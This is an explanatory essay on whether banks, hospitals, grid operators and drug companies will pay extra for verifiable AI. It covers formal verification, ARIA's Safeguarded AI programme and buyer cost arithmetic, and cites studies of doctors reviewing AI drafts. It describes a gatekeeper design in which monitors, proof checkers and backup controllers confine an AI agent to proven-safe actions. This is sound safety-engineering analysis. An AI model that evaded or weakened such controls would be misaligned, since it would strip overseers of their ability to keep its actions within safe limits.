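# Will regulated industries' demand for reliability reward AI designs that can be verified?

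## Assurable designs, regulated buyers and the purchasing decision

An assurable design is an AI system whose important behaviour engineers can prove, bound or fully analyse before anyone uses it. The AI products that have spread fastest since 2022 instead run on large language models, which are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text, code or actions. Nobody can yet fully analyse how such a network arrives at its output. Language models also hallucinate, meaning that some of their output reads as fact but is false or unsupported.

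Regulated buyers are organisations, such as banks, hospitals, armed forces and power companies, that use technology under an authority's supervision and can face penalties or lawsuits when they cause harm. This accountability makes them obvious candidates to pay extra for assurance, which is justified confidence, backed by evidence that others can check, that a system will behave as required.

Whether regulated buyers will pay for verifiable AI matters for AI safety as well as for procurement. Some researchers want developers to replace opaque models with designs that carry guarantees, at least for dangerous uses. The usual worry is that developers who do so will lose to competitors who don't. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note that a high "safety tax" on any safety measure gives companies a reason to skip it. They hope that much of the cost will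 be incurred only once, since each new system should cost little to check after the specifications and tools exist. If some regulated buyers prefer verifiable AI for commercial reasons, a company or country that abandons opaque models need not lose every market. Otherwise, somebody has to mandate or subsidise the change.

### The range of designs

Some AI designs can be verified more fully than others. In a rule-based system, such as hospital software that blocks any prescription above a fixed maximum dose, people write every rule. An engineer can read the rules and often prove that no input gets past them. But the system covers only the cases its designers foresaw.

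An interpretable statistical model learns from data but stays simple enough for a person to read. A credit scorecard, for example, adds points for a loan applicant's income and subtracts points for missed payments, so a bank can work out exactly how one more missed payment would change any applicant's score. The scorecard will still misjudge many applicants, so a buyer can end up with a model that can be fully analyzed but isn't very accurate.

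Neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network with explicit rules or logical reasoning. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which solves olympiad geometry problems, a language model proposes extra points and lines and a logical engine derives what follows from them, so every step of a finished proof obeys the rules of geometry. d'Avila Garcez, a computer scientist at City St George's in London, expects the approach to produce AI that will "never hallucinate". That seems too strong outside fields like geometry, because if the neural part misreads a document, the logical part will reason correctly from a false premise. He acknowledges that the approach is easiest in niche areas with clear rules. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) makes the more modest claim that logical reasoning inside the system allows "verifiable constraints on model outputs".

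A buyer can also leave the language model as it is and add separate software that checks the output against rules or sources before anyone acts on it. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, works through a fictitious bank statement on which a model records a 480,000 payroll payment as money coming in. The running balance no longer adds up, so the checking software sends the entry to a person, and the payment stays out of the accounts until that person resolves it. This works well when the check comes before the action. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) points out that in pharmaceutical quality management a violation counts as a regulatory finding even if a monitor catches it. The paper therefore proposes building the rules into the agent (an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with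 some independence) so that monitors have fewer violations to catch.

The unaided language model, whose output goes straight to the user, is at the far end. In 2023 ChatGPT produced a false accusation of sexual harassment against a US law professor, and no part of the system compared the claim with a source.

These designs are becoming harder to tell apart. According to *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026), leading language models already use solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers, both in training and when answering. A buyer of a language model may well get some of these tools with it. They can improve its answers, but they don't limit what the whole system does if the model can ignore them.

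### What a guarantee covers

The strongest form of assurance is formal verification, a computer-checked mathematical proof that a system meets its specification under stated assumptions. The specification states precisely what the system must and must not do. The assumptions include a model of the system's environment, which *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists among the inputs that any such proof needs.

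A recent case shows how exact these limits are. Anthropic and its partner Theorem report in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that the model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 named entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a modelled version of one type of chip and operating system. Within those limits, the program will exit normally, without a crash or a memory error. The proofs don't cover correctness, so a library can meet the specification and still compute the wrong answer.

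Some requirements are much harder to write down than others. One commenter on Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* notes that a program can come with a proof that it will never run two motors in opposite directions at once, but not with a proof that it will never set off an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. The second proof would need a description of every server the program might reach. Dalrymple and colleagues concede a similar point about chatbots. Engineers routinely write specifications for aircraft controllers and robots, but "never give harmful advice" has no agreed formal meaning, and whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person who gets it.

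The assumed environment may also differ from the real one. Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound: if the model of the world is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proven property will hold in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error chance of 1 in 10,000 per step and 1,000 steps, the bound is about 90%, much lower than the word "proof" suggests. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the method therefore only moves the problem, since someone must now show that the world model matches the world.

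Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replies in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* that the world model can be vague as long as it is right. For example, engineers can build a sound proof on a model that only puts the temperature below 50 degrees. This is a good answer for machinery, where engineers know the physical limits, but it is much less convincing for a system that handles letters from customers, because nobody has shown how to put a useful bound on what people will write or how they will react. One critic who replied to Ammann complained that advocates set natural language aside when they argue that guarantees are feasible. That exclusion means a verifiable product may do only part of the job a buyer needs done.

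### The buyer's calculation

A simple formula puts these considerations into money:

Net value per task = V − C − R − s·e·(1 − k)·D

V is the value of the work, and C is the cost of the system. R is the cost of human review, in which a person inspects the output before it takes effect. The last term is the expected loss from errors. The system makes an error on a fraction e of tasks, and review or checking software catches a fraction k of those errors, so a fraction e·(1 − k) of tasks have errors that get through. Each of these errors does damage D. The buyer bears a share s of that damage, and customers, vendors, insurers or the public bear the rest.

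In an invented example, a bank handles requests worth $20 each. A language model costs $0.50 per request and human review costs $3. The model errs on 2% of requests and reviewers catch 90% of the errors, so 0.2% of requests still go wrong. The assurable system can handle only 60% of requests and staff handle the rest as before, so its V averages $12 over all requests. Its cost averages $8, because people have to write and maintain the specification. It needs no review, and it errs on 0.01% of the requests it handles, or 0.006% of the total.

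Suppose an error does $5,000 of damage and the bank pays all of it. The language model's expected loss is then $10 per request, which leaves 20 − 0.50 − 3 − 10 = $6.50. The assurable system's expected loss is $0.30, which leaves 12 − 8 − 0.30 = $3.70. The language model leaves the bank with more money per request, even though it makes many more errors. The table adds two other cases.

| Damage per error | Share the bank pays | Language model | Assurable system |
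|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | all | $6.50 | $3.70 |
| $10,000 | all | −$3.50 | $3.40 |
| $10,000 | a quarter | $11.50 | $3.85 |

If the damage doubles, the language model loses money and the assurable system becomes the better purchase. If the bank then bears only a quarter of the loss, the language model is again the better purchase, although the total harm per error hasn't changed. The buyer's choice depends on its own loss per error, s times D, and with these figures the choice changes at about $6,440. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds similar abrupt shifts in a more detailed model, where small changes in the ability of the worker or the AI change whether people should delegate a task and whether they should check the result. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) conclude in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that deploying unverified systems can be rational for a firm when others carry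 the risk. How much of the risk others carry depends on contracts, insurance and the courts.

The same arithmetic shows that human review is worth buying if it costs less than the loss it prevents, that is, if R < s·e·k·D. Lonkar derives an equivalent rule: review a field when the probability that it is correct falls below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the chance of an error after review, c the cost of review and L the loss from an error. In the invented example, review costs $3 and prevents $90 of expected loss at the lower damage figure. Without review, the bank would lose an average of $80.50 per request. Review stops being worthwhile only when the bank's own loss per error drops below about $167, which helps explain why people are willing to use unaided models for low-stakes work.

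Real values for these terms vary widely from task to task, even inside one firm. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested four language models on six kinds of document work from financial services. The models extracted fixed fields from fund documents without error, but averaged only 80% on reconciling account balances. One weak model, at 32%, caused most of that shortfall; the two closed commercial models got 97% and 99%. Ahuja also estimated how much output a person would still have to check. With a plain tool, a person would have to check all of it, because reviewers couldn't tell from the output where to look. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share fell to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within 1% in 17 of 20 configurations. The study is small and most of its documents are synthetic, so the exact figures deserve little weight. How many errors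 real reviewers catch is a separate and disputed question.

The formula also makes fallible systems look better than they are, because it has no term for redoing bad work. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, found that the benefit of using a model shrinks when you count the time spent reviewing and redoing its work. D is an average, but a hospital or bank that could lose its licence over one terrible error may care more about the worst case than any average reflects.

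### Where the three views part

People who expect a market for assurable designs think that D is large for these buyers, that s is close to 1, and that verifiable systems will handle more of the work over time. This is the commercial hope behind Safeguarded AI, a British research programme. Coverage has a large effect in the invented example. If the assurable system could handle 90% of requests at the same average cost, it would earn $9.55 per request, more than the language model even at $5,000 per error.

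Others expect regulated buyers to choose language models and manage the errors. They assume that e will keep falling, that review works well enough, or that buyers can shift much of the loss to someone else. If reviewers caught 95% of errors instead of 90%, the language model would earn $6.50 at the $10,000 damage figure, more than the assurable system.

Buyers may pay for checks and proofs around a language model rather than for a different kind of AI. Suppose a checking layer costs another $1 per request and raises k to 97%. The combination then earns $9.50 at the $10,000 damage figure, more than either product alone. In the most ambitious version of this approach, the model must supply a proof with each answer, and a small trusted program rejects any answer whose proof fails. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, notes that hallucinations do little harm in this arrangement, because the proof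 checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again. However, the proof protects the buyer only against errors that the specification rules out.

Autexier, of the German research centre DFKI, writes that engineers have so far used formal methods only where standards require them or where failure is extremely expensive, because the methods take so much effort. This history is a reason for caution about C. Machine-written proofs that take little effort may change that pattern, but they would make proofs around language models easier to produce as well as assurable designs.

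### Demand for reliability and demand for verifiability

Demand for systems that rarely fail is different from demand for systems whose design someone can verify. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and limited harm when things go wrong. They measure all four by running the system many times, which doesn't require anyone to understand how it works inside. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. A system can have either property without the other. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) observes that a system may be safe even though nobody has the tools to establish it, and that people may trust an unsafe system on incomplete evidence.

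Testing is enough for many purchases. Lonkar calculates that about 2,995 independent cases without an error, which a bank can manage, would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. To show a rate below 0.01%, like that of the assurable system in the example, the bank would need about 30,000 error-free cases. Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the same reasoning, a direct test of that target would take around three billion hours without such a failure, so only an analysis of the design can support a claim to meet it.

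Relying on tests also means assuming that future cases will resemble past ones. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them, which would make a safety record from earlier, more polite traffic less reliable. A proof also depends on assumptions, but they are explicit, so a buyer or supervisor can at least check whether they still hold.

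Strong sales of accurate AI to hospitals or banks are therefore weak evidence of a market for assurable designs, since a bank that switches to a language model with fewer errors is paying for reliability, not verifiability. Stronger evidence would be a bank that keeps its scorecard because its staff can explain every score to a supervisor, even though an opaque model would predict defaults better.

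## The case that regulated industries will pay for verifiable AI

The argument is that errors in regulated industries are expensive, and the firms that make them pay much of the cost. Because testing can't rule out a rare disaster, these firms won't use language models for some tasks, however well the models do in tests. A company that could prove its system safe would have no competitors for those tasks and could charge more.

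The fullest attempt to act on this argument is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Parliament created to fund ambitious research. David Dalrymple, who led the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI, designed the programme and was its first director.

### From costly errors to a higher price

Drug distribution is a good example of a market where errors are expensive and the buyer bears the cost. Many medicines have to stay between 2 and 8°C on the way to the patient. If a sensor shows that a shipment has left this range, the manufacturer has to investigate and may have to write off the whole load, even if the drug is undamaged. HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* cites an estimate that these temperature excursions cost the pharmaceutical industry more than $35 billion a year. HASH is a startup that develops AI software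 for this market with ARIA's support, so it has an interest in the argument. These losses come from today's logistics, not from AI. But if an AI ruined a shipment by choosing a bad route, the drug company would lose the stock in the same way, and patients who went without the medicine would also be harmed.

Dalrymple (2024) argues in *Safeguarded AI*, the original thesis of the programme of that name, that the two usual ways to test a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) leave many situations untested. In an evaluation, testers put a finite set of questions to the model and estimate how often it gives an unsafe answer. One bad answer proves that there is a problem, but a clean result reveals little about questions outside the set. Customers also build software that calls a model repeatedly, which creates situations that no evaluation covered. In red-teaming, skilled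 people try to provoke the worst output they can, but they can't try everything. Dalrymple would prefer a limit on the probability of harm that holds for every starting condition in an infinite family, including those that nobody thought to test.

This reasoning is persuasive where failures must be as rare as they are in aviation, but less so for a bank that would accept an error rate it can confirm with ordinary tests.

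Dalrymple expects guarantees to open up work where reliability matters, which he describes as everything "beyond entertainment, media, advertising, and sales". The invented bank from the previous section shows how this could affect the price a vendor can charge. If each error did $5,000 of damage, the vendor of the assurable system would have to cut its average price from $8 to $5.20 to leave the bank as well off as the language model does. But if the bank's supervisor or its own rules prohibited the language model, the vendor could charge up to $11.70 before the bank would be better off leaving the work with its staff.

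So buyers pay the premium mostly because they have no cheaper alternative, and it will last only as long as language models are shut out of regulated industries. That could change if the models improve or if buyers decide that human review is good enough.

In ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), Dalrymple compares the assurances he wants with those of nuclear power and passenger aviation. Both industries spend heavily on assurance, but the law requires them to, so they are weak evidence that buyers would pay for it without a mandate.

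### The neurosymbolic version

In *AI beyond ChatGPT*, Artur d'Avila Garcez (2025) argues that hallucinations are very hard and perhaps impossible to eliminate, and that "it takes only one bad hallucination to destroy trust forever". He thinks developers can't solve this by correcting errors case by case, because a model that solves a problem today may fail at a similar one tomorrow, sometimes just because the names have changed. He also thinks that making a person responsible for the output doesn't solve the problem if that person can't question the system or intervene in it.

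Garcez's alternative is a cycle in which engineers extract rules from a partly trained network, reason formally about what it has learned, and build the result back into the network before training it further. A user can then ask what would happen if some input changed and get an answer through provably sound reasoning. His example is online gambling, where researchers extracted rules from a network that predicts problem gambling and used them to look for indirect gender bias.

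The claim about trust seems too strong. Garcez himself notes that hundreds of millions of people use language models and that we seem to have become desensitised to cases like the false accusation against the law professor. He gives no evidence about how hospitals or banks react to a hallucination, though a hospital may well be less forgiving than the public. He also writes that language models' performance seems to be reaching a plateau, but ARIA changed its plans because models were improving faster than it had expected.

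Garcez wants internal audits, external accreditation, investigative journalism, risk-based regulation and "market shaping" to work together, rather than relying on buyers alone. He is therefore arguing for what an accountable industry would need, and only partly predicting what firms will buy unprompted.

### The gatekeeper design

Dalrymple's original thesis centres on a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI agent act only within limits that someone has proved safe against a model of the world. Setting one up takes several steps:

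1. Frontier models and human experts build a mathematical model of the part of the world in which the agent will act. They also write a safety specification. It might, for example, cap the probability that the agent injures someone who would have been fine if it had done nothing. People audit both the model and the specification, because every later step relies on them.
2. An AI searches for a proof that the agent will stay within the specification. A small program, which engineers have verified separately, checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.
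3. Developers retrain the agent so that its behaviour is easier to prove things about.
4. In operation, a monitor compares incoming data with the world model and raises an alarm if they diverge. If the system can't verify what the agent wants to do, a backup controller takes over. The backup performs worse but has stronger guarantees.

HASH describes how this might work for a refrigerated shipment that is starting to warm up. The agent proposes a different route. The world model contains the likely weather and journey time on each route and the rate at which the drug degrades at each temperature. The gatekeeper uses this model to check whether the new route keeps the risk of spoilage within the limit, and the shipment changes route only if it does. One of HASH's safety requirements is that the system "always correctly detect" temperature excursions, but no proof can guarantee this if a sensor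 fails in a way the world model leaves out.

The gatekeeper uses frontier models to help build the world model and to search for the proofs, and the agent itself starts out as one. The whole system is assurable because the agent's behaviour has to pass a check that people can inspect. A buyer might reasonably see this as an elaborate checking layer, so people who expect a market for assurable designs disagree less than they seem to with people who expect buyers to pay for checks around language models.

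After publishing the first version, Dalrymple widened the programme to include weaker guarantees. Some of the methods he added give estimates that are certain to be correct only in the limit of unlimited computation. A buyer who pays extra for a guarantee would need to know which kind it is getting.

### Target industries and expected savings

Dalrymple set out to refute three objections: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that training an AI to meet such a specification would cost too much, and that no one would use the result because "the economy would only adopt mainstream AI instead". The third objection directly contradicts the market argument. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) call for proposals offered £5.4 million to about ten teams to spend 12 to 15 months learning what customers needed. A second round of a little over £8 million would then pay two to four teams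 to build products. ARIA hoped that at least one operator would be using a safeguarded system in its daily work by 2028.

The target industries included electricity grids, telecommunications, supply chains, clinical trials, transport and medical devices. ARIA looked for problems that scientists already understand, where tiny differences in starting conditions don't greatly change the outcome and where there is an existing method to compare against. It also looked for problems where unreliability was the main barrier to using AI.

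Grid balancing fits this description well. Engineers know the physics, but they have to match supply and demand across a very large number of devices. ARIA pointed out that balancing Britain's grid cost £7 billion in 2022/23 and that even small improvements could save a lot. It didn't forecast a saving, but a 1% cut would save £70 million a year. That money would come from better decisions about which power stations and batteries to run, so in the buyer's formula it counts towards V, the value of the work, rather than the loss from errors. The proof matters because it might persuade a grid operator to hand over control. An equally good controller that earned the operator's trust another way, such as through a long trial alongside human staff, would save just as much.

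ARIA's criteria also exclude much of what regulated firms do with language models, because customer complaints and patient notes have no settled science from which to build a world model. If a safeguarded controller sold well to grid operators, it would mostly replace existing control software and human planners, and the operators could still use language models for office work.

On Dalrymple's assumptions, which are not sales forecasts, his programme could have met its goal with a market for verifiable AI much smaller than the one for ordinary AI. That goal was to make it rational for rival countries to agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees. He thought this possible if such systems earned more than 5% of what unconstrained AI would earn and the research took less than 15 years. In one worked case, guaranteed systems earn 16.9% as much as unconstrained AI for ten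 years, after which the loss ends. At his discount rate of 5.33% a year, those ten years account for about 40.5% of all future value, so a country that accepts the restriction loses about 34% of the total (83.1% of 40.5%) and keeps about 66%.

### The change of course

Nine teams took part in the customer research, and Oxford led two of the projects, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of the two, PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, produced a method for coordinating large numbers of flexible devices at the edge of the grid.

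For the machine-learning strand, ARIA had invited bids by 1 October 2025 for an £18 million grant for one organisation to develop the AI parts of the gatekeeper. It cancelled the grant in November. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary models would soon have many of the necessary abilities "by default", and that ARIA would probably have turned down every bidder. ARIA put the £18 million into open-source tools for writing and checking proofs instead.

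ARIA then also dropped the second round of industrial projects, although the existing ones could finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the round was meant to show that companies could offer powerful AI through a much safer channel than a general chat service. The plan assumed that developers might not make the riskiest models openly available, and ARIA dropped the round because it concluded that this assumption was false.

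ARIA presents this as a point about safety, but it also affects sales. Industrial customers would have a strong reason to accept a gatekeeper if it were the only way to get the most powerful AI. Once anyone can buy similar capability directly, the gatekeeper has to compete on its merits.

Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, took over as director in 2026. In the second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she writes that the programme changed direction because AI had progressed faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools that let AI agents produce verified software and other formal models, and it applies them to cybersecurity first. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight security projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices, and still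 invites proposals for more projects on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page.

None of these reasons was a finding that there were no customers. ARIA stopped the industrial strand before any team had a finished product for a grid operator or drug company to buy or refuse, so the programme provides little evidence about whether such products would sell. Ammann still expects organisations to adopt AI with guarantees for grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trial design. She estimates the benefits there at hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

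Faster AI progress could help the market for verifiable AI, because frontier models that can write both proofs and world models make verifiable systems cheaper to build. It could also hurt that market by reducing the errors of competing language models. Because there is no international agreement, governments are now less likely to require gatekeepers, which makes commercial demand more important.

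The move to cybersecurity won't settle the original question. ARIA deliberately left verified software out of its 2024 call because the AI community already thought it possible and valuable, so we would learn little from good results there about whether a grid operator wants a provable controller. Sales in cybersecurity are also far from certain. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann concedes that formal methods "remain a specialist's instrument" and haven't become an industry standard. Evidently, experts can value a technology for decades without most firms buying it. ARIA takes this risk seriously. Its *Safeguarded AI* (2026) call for cybersecurity proposals describes adoption by infrastructure operators and other users as the programme's "ultimate test of success", and ARIA judges applicants partly on their ability to get their software into use.

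### What drug companies told HASH

The most detailed evidence about customers comes from SAILS, the supply-chain project that HASH ran for ARIA. In 2025 HASH held more than 100 interviews with over 80 supply-chain professionals at more than 40 biopharmaceutical companies. HASH hopes to sell to firms like these, so its account of what they want deserves some caution, although several of its findings are inconvenient for a would-be seller.

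The finding that most favours the market argument is about traceability, which is a separate demand from reliability. *AI Adoption in Biopharmaceutical Supply Chains* (Pickering, 2025) reports from the first 35 or so interviews that staff wouldn't rely on recommendations they couldn't trace, even when the AI made almost no errors, and redid the work themselves. If an AI drafts a production plan in a minute and a planner then spends a day rebuilding it, the company has saved nothing. In the buyer's formula, the cost of review R has risen to the full cost of the job, and a lower error rate won't reduce it.

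But the interviewees wanted to see the reasons for a recommendation, and a formal proof is only one way to provide them. A language model that cites its sources and states its confidence might satisfy many of the same people. In Ahuja's tests, these features reduced the need for checking.

Many interviewees also didn't want full automation in the near future. They wanted to approve and edit AI decisions before they took effect, which current products rarely allow. That weakens the case for a premium, because much of a gatekeeper's commercial appeal is that the AI can act without waiting for a person. HASH argues that human checks won't be enough once AI has to act quickly or on a large scale. Some of the companies do want supply chains that respond to disruption almost by themselves, while others had used AI for nothing more advanced than drafting meeting minutes.

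The most consistent practical obstacle was access to usable data, which is often spread across separate systems or individual machines, and outside suppliers may refuse to share theirs. Planners also rely on a lot of unrecorded knowledge. They override a forecast because they know, for example, that one market always overestimates its demand for a product or that new tariffs are coming. A proof based on a world model that lacked this knowledge could be valid for the model but wrong about the real supply chain.

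HASH therefore expects most companies to start with tools that combine their data, monitor operations and predict problems. Recommendations that a person approves would come later, and automated action last. A drug company could buy the early tools for years without paying for a guarantee. HASH has been giving its platform to pilot partners for free and planned further pilots with multinational firms for 2026. These pilots may show whether the software works and whether planners use it, but a free trial can't show how much a drug company would pay for a proof.

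## The case that regulated buyers will accept language models and manage their errors

Many of the people HASH interviewed at drug companies wanted to approve an AI's decisions before they took effect. Their employers already review junior staff's work this way. Banks and hospitals have supervisors, auditors and money in reserve because their staff make mistakes, and they could use the same arrangements for a language model.

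The other reasons are practical. Language models do work that no verifiable system can do, they cost little to try, and buyers can avoid using them for tasks where nobody would notice a mistake. Competition may also make them more reliable without any effort from the buyer.

### The comparison with human staff

Before rejecting a language model because it makes mistakes, a bank should compare its error rate with that of the clerks who do the work now. The model in the invented example erred on 2% of requests before review. If the clerks err on 3%, the bank would have fewer errors with the model, even without review.

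In medicine, this comparison may already favour AI on some tasks. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports on an essay in the journal JAMA, in which Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that AI working alone may soon provide better care than physicians, even those who use AI. In one study they cite, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302.

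Some of this evidence comes from conditions that favor AI more than a hospital would. In another study from the essay, the physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated exams. Two of the co-authors also have competing interests. Neal Khosla runs the company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai and OpenAI.

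An average error rate also doesn't show that one update can make a model worse on every request at once, while a thousand clerks are unlikely to all start making the same mistake on the same morning. Suppose the invented bank handles a million requests a year. After review, about 2,000 go wrong, which costs $10 million at $5,000 each. If the errors are independent, the total will rarely be more than 5% above or below that, so the bank can set the money aside. But all the requests go through one model. If an update raises its error rate from 2% to 10% and the bank takes a month to notice, about 670 extra errors will get past the reviewers and cost another $3.3 million.

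Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, lists this kind of instability among six risks of putting language models into regulated products. A model's provider can change how the product behaves without anyone touching the product's own code. Zhou recommends repeating the tests after each change and continuing to monitor. That should shorten the month in the example, but the bank can only repeat tests it has thought of.

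### Work without a verifiable substitute

A gatekeeper can't cover replies to patients' messages, among other jobs, so a hospital must either use a language model or have a doctor type every reply. In the buyer's formula, V for an assurable system is close to zero for this job, and a low error rate can't make up for that.

Starting to use a language model is also cheap. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI charges $8 per million tokens that GPT-6.2 Astra reads and $40 per million that it writes. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) If the model reads 3,000 tokens and writes 2,000, including its reasoning, the reply costs about ten cents. The hospital doesn't have to write a specification first, and it can stop after a month if the doctors dislike the drafts. But if a person checks each reply at the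 invented bank's $3 per review, the review costs about thirty times as much as the model.

Buyers can limit the harm from language models' errors by choosing which tasks to give them. Hari Gopalkrishnan, the technology chief of Bank of America, describes such a policy in a report by Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI in regulated industries*. The bank reviews every AI project for 16 kinds of risk, and for now it prefers agents that assist employees over agents that act alone. It also often decides not to use AI at all. Gopalkrishnan thinks firms rush to AI "when deterministic models do a plenty good job".

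That last remark gives some support to people who favour verifiable systems, since a fixed decision rule is about as verifiable as software gets. But it also suggests that a new kind of verifiable AI might struggle to compete. If a bank uses simple rules wherever they work and language models for the rest, the new product has to do something the rules can't, and do it better than a language model supervised by a person.

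A model confined to dull work can still make harmful errors. The assistant in Zhou's case study answers questions about a clinical research platform and is supposed to refuse medical questions, but if it gives the wrong dates for a patient's visit, the trial may break its own protocol. Confinement works best where mistakes are obvious without a separate check, as when a misread payment throws off an account balance. It works less well for letters, because nothing alerts the reader to an omission.

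### How many errors people catch

This approach makes sense only if human review works well. In the invented example, where an error costs $5,000, reviewers must catch about 87% of the model's errors for the model to beat the assurable system. The example assumed they catch 90%, but doctors in recent experiments caught a much smaller share.

In a simulation described in PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area edit AI-written replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained either a false statement or a potentially harmful omission. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed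 to deal with the errors properly. All but one of them sent at least one faulty reply, Medical Economics reports. Yet 75% of the physicians thought the drafts were safe.

Those figures suggest that the physicians fixed only 25% to 35% of the errors. If the invented bank's reviewers caught 30%, the bank would lose $53.50 on each request the language model handled, instead of earning $6.50. The study is too small and too far from banking to use its numbers in a real budget, but it does show that a qualified person's signature may provide very little assurance that errors have been fixed.

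The second experiment, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, is a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. One group's advice was sound, while the researchers had planted errors in the other group's advice on three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

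The physicians who received sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those who received flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's top diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time and the second group's 76.1%. If the planted errors lowered accuracy only in the three cases that contained them, the second group got the top diagnosis right in about 62% of those cases.

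The trial doesn't show that doctors would do better without AI, because both groups had access to it. Half the cases also came with bad advice, which is far more than a good current model would give. It isn't clear which way this biases the result. Frequent errors might put doctors on their guard, in which case they would miss a larger share of errors if errors were rarer.

The trial's physicians seem to have resisted bad advice better than Biro's physicians corrected bad drafts. The difference in tasks may explain some of this, since a doctor has to think about a case to diagnose it but can send a finished draft without doing so. A buyer could therefore get better review by asking staff to reach their own answer before they see the model's, but then the model would save them little time.

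Evidence from outside the laboratory is less exact. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) searched four large collections of scientific papers for citations that match no known publication. It used the rate before language models as a baseline for ordinary mistakes and treated the later excess as a sign of invented references. Checking whether a reference exists is easy, yet scientists failed to catch these in their own papers. This suggests that people often skip easy checks, though the comparison with banks is loose because banks have stronger reasons to check than most scientists do.

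Human review may also make results worse if models become better than their reviewers. Emanuel and his co-authors cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that combining people with AI improved on people alone when the people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. They attribute the worse results partly to experts who override good advice because they distrust algorithms. They also point to deskilling, which researchers have already observed in endoscopists who use AI during colonoscopies.

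People both accept bad advice and reject good advice, so requiring someone to approve every output can't be relied on to reduce errors. Reviewers make the most sense where they know something the model doesn't, as drug companies' planners often do.

### The cost of checking

Review can also use up the time the model was supposed to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis by its researchers of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. The researchers compared real replies with drafts from six models, including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The drafts often contained errors and irrelevant details, and many failed to ask the patient an obvious follow-up question. C4TBH reports that correcting a draft could take longer than writing the reply from scratch.

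The time clinicians spend checking drafts can be reduced. The same team trained the models to write more like the doctors, which it thinks could save a doctor an hour or two a day, according to Today's Hospitalist. Shorter drafts also helped. But Timothy Burdick, a doctor on the team, doesn't expect the system will ever be able to answer patients without a clinician, so some of the checking will remain.

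*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024 and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. The software wrote a draft for every message, although 80% of the messages never received a reply, so staff had more to read for no benefit. Today's models would write better drafts, but that would not help with messages that need no reply.

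Review can be worth paying for even when reviewers miss most errors. If the bank's reviewers catch 30% of errors instead of 90%, the loss per error at which review pays for itself rises from $167 to $500. At $5,000 per error, review is still worth its cost, but the bank should probably not use this model with reviewers who miss so many errors.

### Competition on reliability

If reviewers miss most errors, the buyer needs a model that makes fewer. In the invented example, with reviewers who catch 30% of errors, the model's error rate would have to fall from 2% to below about 0.37% for the model to beat the assurable system. Developers have good reason to reduce errors this much because customers can switch.

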